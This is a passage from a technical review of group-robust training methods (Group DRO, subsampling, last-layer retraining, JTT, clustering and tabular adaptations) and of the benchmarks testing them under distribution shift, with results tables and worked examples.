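| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
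| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO scored 11 to 41 points higher than ordinary training on the worst group. Equal weighting achieved most of this gain on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it emphasized the rare group too much at the expense of the others.

The gains came with a drop of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy, so ordinary training is better for a target that resembles the source. The formula for a changed mix gives how much the target must differ before group DRO is better. Suppose the same group is worst for both models, and the target consists of the training mix plus extra cases from that group. Group DRO then has the higher overall accuracy once the extra cases make up about 5% of the target for CelebA, or about 11% for Waterbirds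 and MultiNLI.

### Discarding data until the groups are equal

Idrissi and colleagues tested the much simpler method of discarding examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Half of the remaining waterbirds are on land and half on water, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird.

Subsampling also works in networks that fit all their training data. An example with a small weight can still affect where the network draws the boundary between classes, but a discarded example cannot. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by an average of 10.3 points for Group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that enlarging a network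 that already fits its training data increased worst-group error under reweighting and reduced it under subsampling.

With full tuning, subsampling came within two points of Group DRO on average and trained about seven times faster. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and subsampling scored 68.9%. Only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs contain one of the negation words that act as the misleading clue. Subsampling keeps just 9,126 of about 206,000 pairs, so it discards many pairs that a network could use to learn what sentences mean.

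All the methods in this comparison, including those that train without group labels, needed group labels in held-out data to choose their settings. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points for subsampling and about 15 for Group DRO.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer makes the prediction by weighting the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose correcting only this layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains the whole network as usual, then replaces the last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

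This can work if the earlier layers already represent both the bird and the background, and the last layer relies too much on the background. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. A network trained on images where 95% of the birds matched their background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey images. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds went from 38.4% on normal images to 94% on grey ones.

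DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. It needs little data. Jo and colleagues counted 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set, so a balanced set of the four groups holds 728 photographs.

These photographs should not come from the network's own training data. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% accuracy on CelebA's worst group with held-out images, while Jo and colleagues reached 80.7% when they retrained the layer on training images. A likely reason is that the network already fits its training images, so their features look more reliable than those of new images.

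A new last layer cannot use information that the earlier layers have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues made artificial images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the new layer could not reliably identify the vehicle. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) instead retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

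### When the worst group is simply noisy

A group can have the highest loss because its labels are unreliable or its outcomes are hard to predict, and giving the group more weight will not solve either problem. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. The outcome is always 0.1 in group 1, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability in group 2. A model must predict the same number for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

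| Prediction | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Group DRO gives a prediction of 0.6, which lowers the loss on group 2 by 0.03 but raises it on group 1 by 0.21. Even the ideal prediction for group 2, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25.

When Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) flipped 20% of the training labels in one of three groups, Group DRO trained only on that group. *Focus on the Common Good*, their paper, proposes instead choosing the group whose training step most reduces the average loss over all groups. This lowered the worst-group loss on test data from 0.35 to 0.25.

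Agarwal and Zhang's remedy is to minimise the highest regret across groups. A group's regret is the model's loss on that group minus the lowest loss that any available model could reach on it. In their example, predicting 0.3 gives the two groups regrets of 0 and 0.03, while predicting 0.6 gives them regrets of 0.21 and 0, so the method selects 0.3.

They also show that minimizing the highest regret can lead to a poor choice of model. Suppose model A has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, model B has 0.51 and 0.40, and model C has 0 and 1. The lowest loss is 0 on the first group, from C, and 0.40 on the second, from B, so the highest regret is 0.50 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.60 for C. The method selects A over B because A's loss on the first group is 0.01 lower, although its loss on the second is 0.50 higher.

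In practice, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate it for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. They train separate models for each group, measure the loss on held-out patients, and subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups. Their system reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. But it also shares information between groups in a new way, so this figure does not measure the benefit of regret alone.

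Very small groups can cause similar trouble. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes how Group DRO's weights can collapse onto a single hard group in small datasets. In the paper's dataset, one group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training examples. A penalty for unequal weights prevented the collapse.

### When a group itself changes

Group DRO guards against changes in the proportions of the training groups, but not against changes in the people within a group. Jo and colleagues tested this by altering the smallest group in each dataset. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, while all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard version.

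They propose a hierarchical ambiguity set, which allows for both kinds of change. It contains every population of the form

Σ q(g) × Q(g), with Q(g) within a distance ε(g) of D(g).

As before, q can be any mix. Q(g) is a changed version of group g, in which each example keeps its label but its representation in the network can move by up to ε(g). This measure is called the infinite-order Wasserstein distance. Re-weighting the training examples would not be enough, because no weighting of photographs without glasses produces a photograph of a man with glasses.

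Jo and colleagues set the limit ε(g) to a constant divided by √n_g, because a small sample is a less reliable guide to its group. In CelebA, this lets the representations of blond men move about seven times as far as those of women who are not blond. The algorithm adds one step to Group DRO. It first moves the example's representation, up to the limit, in the direction that most increases the loss, then uses the moved representation to update the group weights and the model. This favours models whose predictions change little when the representation does.

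On the altered CelebA, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, about 12 points higher than Group DRO, while its average accuracy was about one point lower. In an altered Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds in testing. There the method scored 93.7%, compared with 91.7% for Group DRO. Jo and colleagues also corrected a known error in the original Waterbirds, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. The correction raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger gain than the new method achieved on the altered dataset.

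*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also accounts for uncertainty both about the mix of groups and within each group. *TPO* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained on people's preferences between answers, where the groups' shares, prompts and preferences can all change.

The hierarchical method protects only against changes no larger than ε(g) allows. It still scored 18 points lower on blond men with glasses than on the worst group in the standard test. A larger ε would cover bigger changes, but the model would also be trained for many that never happen.

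## What can be done when the groups were not recorded?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and many datasets have none. Sometimes the law prevents collecting them, as in the US, where credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race outside mortgage lending. Some companies prefer not to ask their users for sensitive details. Labelling can also cost too much. To group online comments by the people they mention, someone has to read every comment and mark each identity in it. And sometimes nobody thought of the group, as with the pneumothorax patients who had no chest drain.

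Researchers have two main kinds of remedy. One guards against poor predictions for any subpopulation above a certain size. The other guesses the groups from the data and then trains the model as if the guesses were correct.

### The worst share of losses

Suppose a developer doesn't know the groups but expects each to make up at least a share α of the population. Any set of at least αn of the n training examples could then be a group. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the highest average loss over all such sets. If ℓ(i) is the loss on example i, then

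CVaR = the maximum, over all weights q, of Σ q(i) × ℓ(i)

where the weights are never negative, add up to one, and may not exceed 1/(αn) each.

The weighted average loss is largest when the examples with the highest losses each get the most weight the cap allows, 1/(αn). The weights sum to 1, so αn examples use up all the weight, and the CVaR is the mean of the worst α share of losses. No group that makes up at least a share α of the examples can have a higher average loss, because weighting its members equally also respects the cap.

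If eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and two have a loss of 0.9, the average loss is 0.26, but the average over the worst fifth (the CVaR with α = 0.2) is 0.9. With α = 0.5 the CVaR is 0.42, because the worst half also includes three of the small losses. With α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary average.

The CVaR can be far higher than the risk of any real group. If a model is wrong on 20% of every group, the worst fifth of its cases are all errors, so the CVaR of the error rate is 100%. More generally, if the overall error rate is e, the error rate in the worst α share is e/α, up to a limit of 100%. Below that limit, the model with the lowest e also has the lowest e/α, so choosing a model by the CVaR of its error rate gives the same result as choosing by its overall error rate. CVaR training can differ from ordinary training only because training losses are graded, so that a confident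 mistake has a higher loss than a narrow one.

### When badly served users leave

A model's errors can also change who is in the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that keep retraining a model on their current users. A badly served group loses users, which gives it less influence on the next model. In their analysis, each group follows the rule

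users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

Suppose the share of a group's users who stay each round is one minus the group's error rate. If each group gains 1,000 new users a round, a group with a constant error rate of 10% settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a constant error rate of 50% settles at 2,000.

A model that treats groups equally at first may not continue to do so. Suppose a model must predict one number for everyone, the right number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the distance from the right number. While the groups are equal in size, predicting 0 treats them equally and is as good overall as any other number between −1 and 1. If one group becomes even slightly larger, the best prediction jumps to that group's number. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task with two groups of equal size. With ordinary training,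 one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while with DRO it stayed at about 80%.

Their version of DRO is related to CVaR. It guards against every population whose chi-square divergence from the training data, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most (1/α − 1)², where α is the minimum share. For a minimum share of 20%, this limit is 16. Training ignores examples with losses below a threshold and, for the rest, minimises the average squared amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 1.3 gets twice the weight of a loss of 0.9, whereas CVaR would weight them equally.

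Hashimoto and colleagues then tested text-autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten systems, one with ordinary training and one with DRO for each of five mixes of the two dialects. A thousand online workers each copied ten tweets with the help of one system, rated it from 1 to 5, and reported whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of workers who said they would stay from 70% to 85%. Results for the other group were slightly worse. By the rule above, a group that keeps 85% of its users each round settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%. But the workers copied tweets in an assigned dialect, which may not have been their own, and none of them actually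 left a service.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people for whom the model has the highest loss may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Are the hardest examples just mislabelled?

The main objection to this approach is that a wrong label can also give an example a high loss. Classical robust statistics discards outliers for this reason, while DRO gives them more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave open whether one method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

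In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 records, 800 come from cities and 200 from the countryside, and 5% of the labels in each place are wrong. The model has a loss of 0.1 on correctly labelled city records, 0.9 on correctly labelled country records and 3 on mislabelled records. With α = 20%, the worst fifth contains all 50 mislabelled records and 150 correctly labelled country records, so a quarter of the weight goes to wrong labels. With α = 5%, all the weight goes to wrong labels. Group DRO with recorded groups is less affected by scattered label errors, because it averages them with the correct labels in each group.

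One reply is to guard only against shifts in chosen features. The developer averages the loss over everyone with the same values of those features, then looks for the worst share. If the chosen feature is place, the developer compares an average loss of 0.245 in the cities with 1.005 in the countryside. The worst fifth is now the countryside, where only 5% of the labels are wrong. This method protects against an X-shift in the chosen features, but not against a change in a group that those features don't distinguish. It also fails if the label errors are concentrated in one place. With many features, hardly any two people have the same values, so the developer has to average over similar people and assume that their expected losses are similar.

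Another reply is to assume that real groups have some structure, such as a shared appearance, which scattered label errors lack. Most methods that guess the groups rely on this assumption.

The objection is hard to test on real data, but concentrating on high losses has often worked poorly. Kim and colleagues used the chi-square method to adapt TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables described earlier. On five datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with the plain average loss, 47.2% with the chi-square method at α = 0.6, and 37.1% at α = 0.1. The plain average also did best on census income. These results show that high losses were a poor guide to the groups that mattered, but not that wrong labels were the reason.

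### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's errors to find examples from neglected groups. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early, before it fits every example.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with each listed example repeated several times.

They compared worst-group accuracy on the three datasets from the Group DRO experiments and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

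| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO with recorded groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was about four points lower than that of ordinary training.

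The list of errors identifies the groups only roughly. In Waterbirds, it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but four fifths of the listed images came from other groups. When Liu and colleagues swapped every listed image for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The gain therefore came mostly from the changed mix of groups rather than from the particular images the first model misclassified. In MultiNLI, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the list, compared with 1.0% of the training data, which may explain the smaller gain there.

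JTT and CVaR both emphasise examples with high losses, but JTT keeps a fixed list of them, while CVaR selects the highest-loss share of the data anew at every step. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of CVaR's selection during training. Updating JTT's list every ten passes through the data lowered its worst-group accuracy to 77.1%.

JTT still needs some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. As few as 119 labelled images were enough for Waterbirds. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, lower than with ordinary training.

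### Clustering what the network has learned

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in a network's internal representations. In a network that classified skin lesions, for instance, the representations of benign images with coloured patches were separate from those of benign images without them, although the labels did not record patches. GEORGE trains a network as usual, clusters the representations within each class, and runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so Sohoni and colleagues split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and then filtered out the spurious ones.

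Clustering may work because a network's accuracy can differ between two groups within a class only if the network represents them differently. But the clusters may reflect some other difference that is easier to detect and doesn't affect accuracy.

Across four image tasks, GEORGE cut the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO using the true subclass labels. Neither method can help much when a subclass is hard to classify because it closely resembles another class.

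*Just Train Twice* (JTT) and GEORGE both depend on what the first model learned. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that a first model which overfits can spoil JTT's second stage, since a model that gets every training example right leaves an empty list of errors. It also raises the ethical concern that someone could misuse the guessed labels. If the guessed groups closely follow ethnicity, a company that chose not to collect data on ethnicity has still created a similar record.

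### Guessing groups for a pretrained tabular model

Until recently, researchers tested these methods mostly on images and text. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained tabular models with a method called DR-TFM. In the simulation described earlier, TabPFN was right on only about 31% of the worst group. One of the two features was linked to the label in the training data but not in the balanced test data. A rule that used only the other feature would have been right about 80% of the time in every group.

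TabPFN gives each labelled training row an attention weight, and its predicted probability for a class is the total weight of the rows with that label. For a typical test case from a majority group, 97% of the weight went to rows from the same group, but for a typical minority case only 23% did, so its prediction depended mostly on majority rows.

DR-TFM changes these weights without changing how TabPFN represents the rows:

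1. Run the training rows through TabPFN and record its embedding of each, a list of 512 numbers.
2. Cluster the embeddings separately within each class. An automatic criterion chose two clusters per class in every real dataset, which gives four guessed groups.
3. Use 70% of the rows as labelled examples for the vote and keep 30% for measuring the loss.
4. Run Group DRO on the guessed groups, but train only a small network that rescales the new case's query, the list of numbers that TabPFN compares with each labelled row.
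5. Keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data, again using the guessed groups.

The small network has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of TabPFN's 53 million. If u is the query, k(i) the corresponding list for row i, and s the list of scaling factors, then

weight of row i is proportional to exp(Σ k(i) × u × s)

where the sum runs over the positions in the lists. Suppose the lists have two positions, the query is (1, 1), and rows A and B have the lists (2, 0) and (0, 1). Without scaling, A gets e¹, or 2.7 times, the weight of B. Scaling factors of 0.5 and 1.5 reduce this to e^(−0.5), or 0.6 times. In the simulation, training the factors raised the weight on rows from a typical minority case's own group from 23% to 56%, and lowered it from 97% to 64% for a typical majority case.

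A second version of DR-TFM replaces the guessed groups with up to ten subsets of the training rows. TabPFN makes predictions from each subset, and training guards against the worst mix of these predictions and against small changes in the embeddings.

Kim and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets. For each of several attributes, such as sex or age, they combined the attribute with the label to form four groups and found the lowest accuracy among the four. They then averaged these lowest accuracies over the attributes.

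| What the model predicts | TabPFN | GEORGE | DR-TFM, guessed groups | DR-TFM, subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (UCI Adult) | 49.2% | 60.2% | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Customer opens a deposit account | 43.0% | 73.3% | 80.1% | 78.4% |
| Credit-card default | 31.1% | 56.6% | 60.4% | 57.9% |
| Online visit ends in a purchase | 58.3% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| Taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes | 58.2% | 52.8% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
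| Average | 47.94% | 62.89% | 72.57% | 69.31% |

The average with guessed groups is slightly higher than the 71.79% that Group DRO reached when trained from scratch with recorded groups. Most of the gain came from the training objective. Tuning the same 8,320 parameters to minimise average loss gave 47.34%, whereas running Group DRO on all of TabPFN's parameters gave 68.98%. Using eight clusters per class instead of two lowered the average to 61.39%.

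Every group here is defined partly by its label, so part of the gain could come from giving more weight to the rarer outcome. Fine-tuning TabPFN with equal total weight on each outcome reached only 48.35%, which suggests that this weighting doesn't explain the whole gain, although that test also differed in other training settings. With guessed groups, accuracy averaged equally over the groups rose from 73.75% to 79.31%. That average doesn't show how accuracy changed in the original mix, where the rare groups count for less.

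### Census income and the cost of a wrong guess

The guesses were less reliable on census income data. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for models tested in the state where they were trained or in a different one. The last column shows DR-TFM with groups based on recorded sex, race and income.

| Training and test states | TabPFN | DR-TFM, guessed groups | DR-TFM, recorded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
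| Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 76.4% |
| Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |
| Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 76.1% |
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 76.3% |

Guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy by eight to ten points in four cases and lowered it by about six in the two cases where the model was trained in Massachusetts. Recorded groups raised it in all six. The method and the network were the same, so the guessed groups probably did not match the groups in the test, as Kim and colleagues suggest for the move from Massachusetts to Michigan. The version with subsets also lowered worst-group accuracy in both Massachusetts cases, but when models moved between states it did better on average (71.9%) than guessed groups (68.3%) or TabPFN (64.2%).

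Other pretrained models showed the same pattern. DR-TFM raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, for all four models that Kim and colleagues tried, but it lowered the accuracy of one of them, Google's TabFM, from 77.1% to 64.8% in Massachusetts. A developer without group labels could not have foreseen this drop, because the method chooses its final version by accuracy on the guessed groups.

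### ProME and the value of a few group labels

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026), a method for images and text, estimates the groups during training but uses recorded ones at the end. It computes an average representation, or prototype, for each class. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's. If the network relies on the background, a waterbird on land should have a small margin. ProME splits the training data in half at the median margin and penalises differences in loss between the halves.

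This is a coarse guess. About 5% of the birds in the Waterbirds training set are on the unexpected background, so even if a perfect ranking put all of them in the low-margin half, they would make up only about 10% of it.

ProME then takes several saved versions of the network and retrains the last layer of each on held-out data with group labels, as in deep feature reweighting. It keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data. ProME therefore uses the group labels both to fit the final classifier and to select it.

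Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Most of the improvement came from CivilComments. Wang and colleagues took the earlier results from papers with different experimental set-ups.

Their own tests suggest that most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from the recorded labels. Before the last layer was retrained, removing the penalty on differences between the halves lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0%. After retraining, the scores were 90.3% with the penalty and 90.7% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. By comparison, XRM, an earlier method that infers the groups and uses no recorded group labels even for selection, averaged 83.1% on the three datasets when combined with Group DRO.

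## Do the robustness methods beat ordinary training?

Robustness methods often beat ordinary training on images and text when the training data contain a misleading clue or a rare label. They have not reliably beaten it when a model trained on census or traffic records is used in a new place. The best evidence comes from benchmarks that compare many methods on the same datasets. A paper that introduces a method is weaker evidence, because its authors choose the datasets and have less reason to tune the competing methods carefully.

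### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with 19 other methods on 12 datasets of images, text and clinical notes. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset, then retrained the best version with three random seeds. In total, they trained over 10,000 models.

In the hardest test, neither the training data nor the held-out data used to choose settings had group labels, so methods that need groups used the classes as groups. Group DRO therefore protected only against a change in how common each class was, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrained the last layer on data with balanced classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy. "Class resampling" means drawing training examples from every class equally often.

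| Dataset | Ordinary training | Class resampling | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 70.0% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 55.0% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Average of the other eight | 62.5% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 59.9% | 64.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

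The whole average gain comes from four datasets, and more than half of Group DRO's gain comes from CheXpert alone. On the other eight datasets, all three methods did slightly worse on average than ordinary training. Class resampling is far simpler than Group DRO but scored almost the same. Methods that concentrate on high losses did little or nothing for the worst group, with JTT averaging 60.1% and CVaR 57.8%.

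Group DRO can do better than this test shows if it is given proper groups. When Yang and colleagues supplied group labels for the training data, its worst-group accuracy rose considerably. Ordinary training and JTT do not use these labels, so their results did not change.

### Which mechanisms the methods can fix

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues trained each network's representation and its final layer (the classifier) separately, either normally or with balanced data. They then grouped the datasets by dominant mechanism, using the four described earlier. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

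| Dominant mechanism | Balancing the representation | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Group absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With a spurious correlation or a rare class, ordinary training had already produced useful features, but the final layer combined them badly. Balancing that layer fixed much of the problem. With attribute imbalance, the features themselves needed to improve, and balancing them helped only a little. When a group was absent from training, balancing could not help because the group had no examples to give more weight to.

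### Twenty-two methods on tabular data

Liu and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion with WhyShift, their testbed for tabular data. In 2023 they compared 22 methods, including DRO, methods for rare classes and methods that enforce fairness between groups, and found that none did consistently well. DRO was competitive for taxi trips, for predicting who had moved house and for the constructed shift from young to old Californians, but did worse than other methods in the remaining four settings. The methods for rare classes and fairness used XGBoost as their base model and did about as well as XGBoost alone.

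Ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, were among the most accurate methods in the target in six of the seven settings. But they lost about as much accuracy as other models from source to target. They probably scored higher in the target because they had fitted the source better.

In the revised study of November 2024, Liu and colleagues analysed 60,000 configurations of DRO and methods for rare classes. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how the researchers chose its settings had more effect than the ambiguity set or its size.

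In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong, one of the researchers, gives more detail from an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The ambiguity set had inconsistent effects on the income and insurance tasks. DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state, which is close to what it is meant to protect.

One reason is that the worst populations in the ambiguity set did not resemble real states, and protecting against such populations can make a model much less accurate. When the researchers trained tree ensembles on the worst-case population that one DRO method had found for the insurance task, accuracy improved in the worst of the 50 target states but fell considerably overall.

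### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two studies differ mainly in the type of shift they tested. Most of the gains in Yang and colleagues' study came from datasets with a spurious correlation or a rare class. In both cases, the training data contain the necessary examples, but in the wrong proportions. WhyShift consists mostly of moves between places, where the largest losses usually came from a changed link between features and outcome (a Y|X-shift). Giving some source records more weight adds no information about wages or traffic in another place.

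The type of data also matters, because census records leave out more of what determines the outcome than images or sentences do. In the earlier example, the share of degree holders fluent in the local language fell from 95% to 20%, and the data did not record fluency. If men and women were equally fluent, giving more weight to either sex would leave that share at 95% in the training data, so the method would not protect against the fall in fluency. Liu and colleagues did group the census data by sex, and they grouped the accident and taxi data by hour of the day.

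Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that choosing the wrong groups can also make these methods fail on images. In one of their four datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that having a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test images, pacemakers and the diagnosis were unrelated. They built the other three datasets the same way and tried four methods with up to 15 ways of defining groups.

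Balancing the data by sex to close the accuracy gap between the sexes leaves the misleading link between pacemaker and diagnosis in place. Whatever weight each sex gets, the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in 80% to 95% of the training data, when it should match in 50%. Across the four datasets, grouping by sex or its equivalent did worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by the misleading attribute and the label worked much better, even for the gap between the sexes or their equivalents. On average, it raised accuracy on the worse-served of those two groups from 70.5% to 77.9%, while grouping by sex or its equivalent lowered it to 69.4%. Overall, the same methods could raise the AUROC by more than 0.07 or lower it by up to 0.08, depending on the groups.

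The two benchmarks also use different measures. Yang and colleagues mainly report worst-group accuracy, while Liu and colleagues mainly report average accuracy in the target. A method that loses two points on average but gains ten on the worst group would therefore look better than ordinary training in the first benchmark but worse in the second. Liu and colleagues also ran DRO on neural networks, which are often less accurate than tree ensembles on tabular data. This puts DRO at a disadvantage against XGBoost, but it doesn't explain why methods built on XGBoost also failed to improve on it.

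### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Gains on image data may also be smaller than they first appear. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. They tuned every method, including ordinary training, separately on each dataset. They then picked the ordinary model whose accuracies on the two groups were jointly closest to the best they had observed for each group. They therefore used group labels to choose the settings for ordinary training, which many earlier comparisons did not allow.

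The next table gives the score on the worse-served group. The score is accuracy for most datasets and AUROC (multiplied by 100) for the two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k. RandAugment randomly distorts the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and uses no group labels.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
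| CelebA, sex | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| UTKFace, race | 91.8 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| FairFace, sex | 66.3 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Facet, sex | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000, age | 84.7 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Fitz17k, skin type | 88.4 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds, background | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.1 | 84.5 |

DFR gained almost five points on Waterbirds but at most 0.2 on any other dataset. Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds may make methods look more effective than they are, because a link between birds and backgrounds seems easier to remove than the differences between groups of people. However, they define groups by attribute alone, so waterbirds on land, the hardest group in earlier tests, are grouped with the much more numerous landbirds on land. Their results therefore do not contradict the large gains that Group DRO and DFR achieved on groups defined by both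 attribute and label.

RandAugment matched or beat ordinary training on the worse-served group in all seven datasets. Tan and colleagues describe this as an improvement in fairness, but in their results the gap between the groups widened slightly in five of the datasets. RandAugment mostly helped both groups, which is more useful to a developer who wants fewer errors than to one who needs equal error rates.

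Larger pretrained models have had a similar effect. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested assistants released in 2024 and 2025 that accept images and text. In each family, the largest version was more accurate on the worse-served group than the smallest. But the gap between groups did not always shrink. It grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points in LLaVA-1.6 as the model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, and fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points between the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3.

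On tabular data, methods that helped one group often harmed another. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined methods that reduce bias in decisions about people. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate (sensitivity) rose significantly in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the privileged group's rate fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Whether such a method beats ordinary training depends on how much each group's gains and losses matter, which accuracy alone does not measure.

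Pretrained tabular models have had less independent testing. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is, by its own account, the first evaluation of these models under distribution shift. It covers three datasets and three types of shift. The evidence for gains from DR-TFM, the TabPFN adaptation method described earlier, still comes from tests by Kim and colleagues, who developed it.

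### When the number of groups grows

Most standard tests have only a few groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) creates more by using software to redraw photographs in different visual styles. Each class of object has one main style, and only a small fraction of its images are in the others. The paper compares seven methods on eight datasets, each with 2 to 12 classes and the same number of styles, which makes 4 to 144 groups.

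Discarding data until the groups were equal in size worked about as well as Group DRO and sometimes much better. Mussard and colleagues suggest that Group DRO can put too much weight on small or noisy groups. As the number of groups grew, ordinary training caught up. With 144 groups, none of the methods that work without group labels did significantly better than ordinary training on any of the eight datasets.

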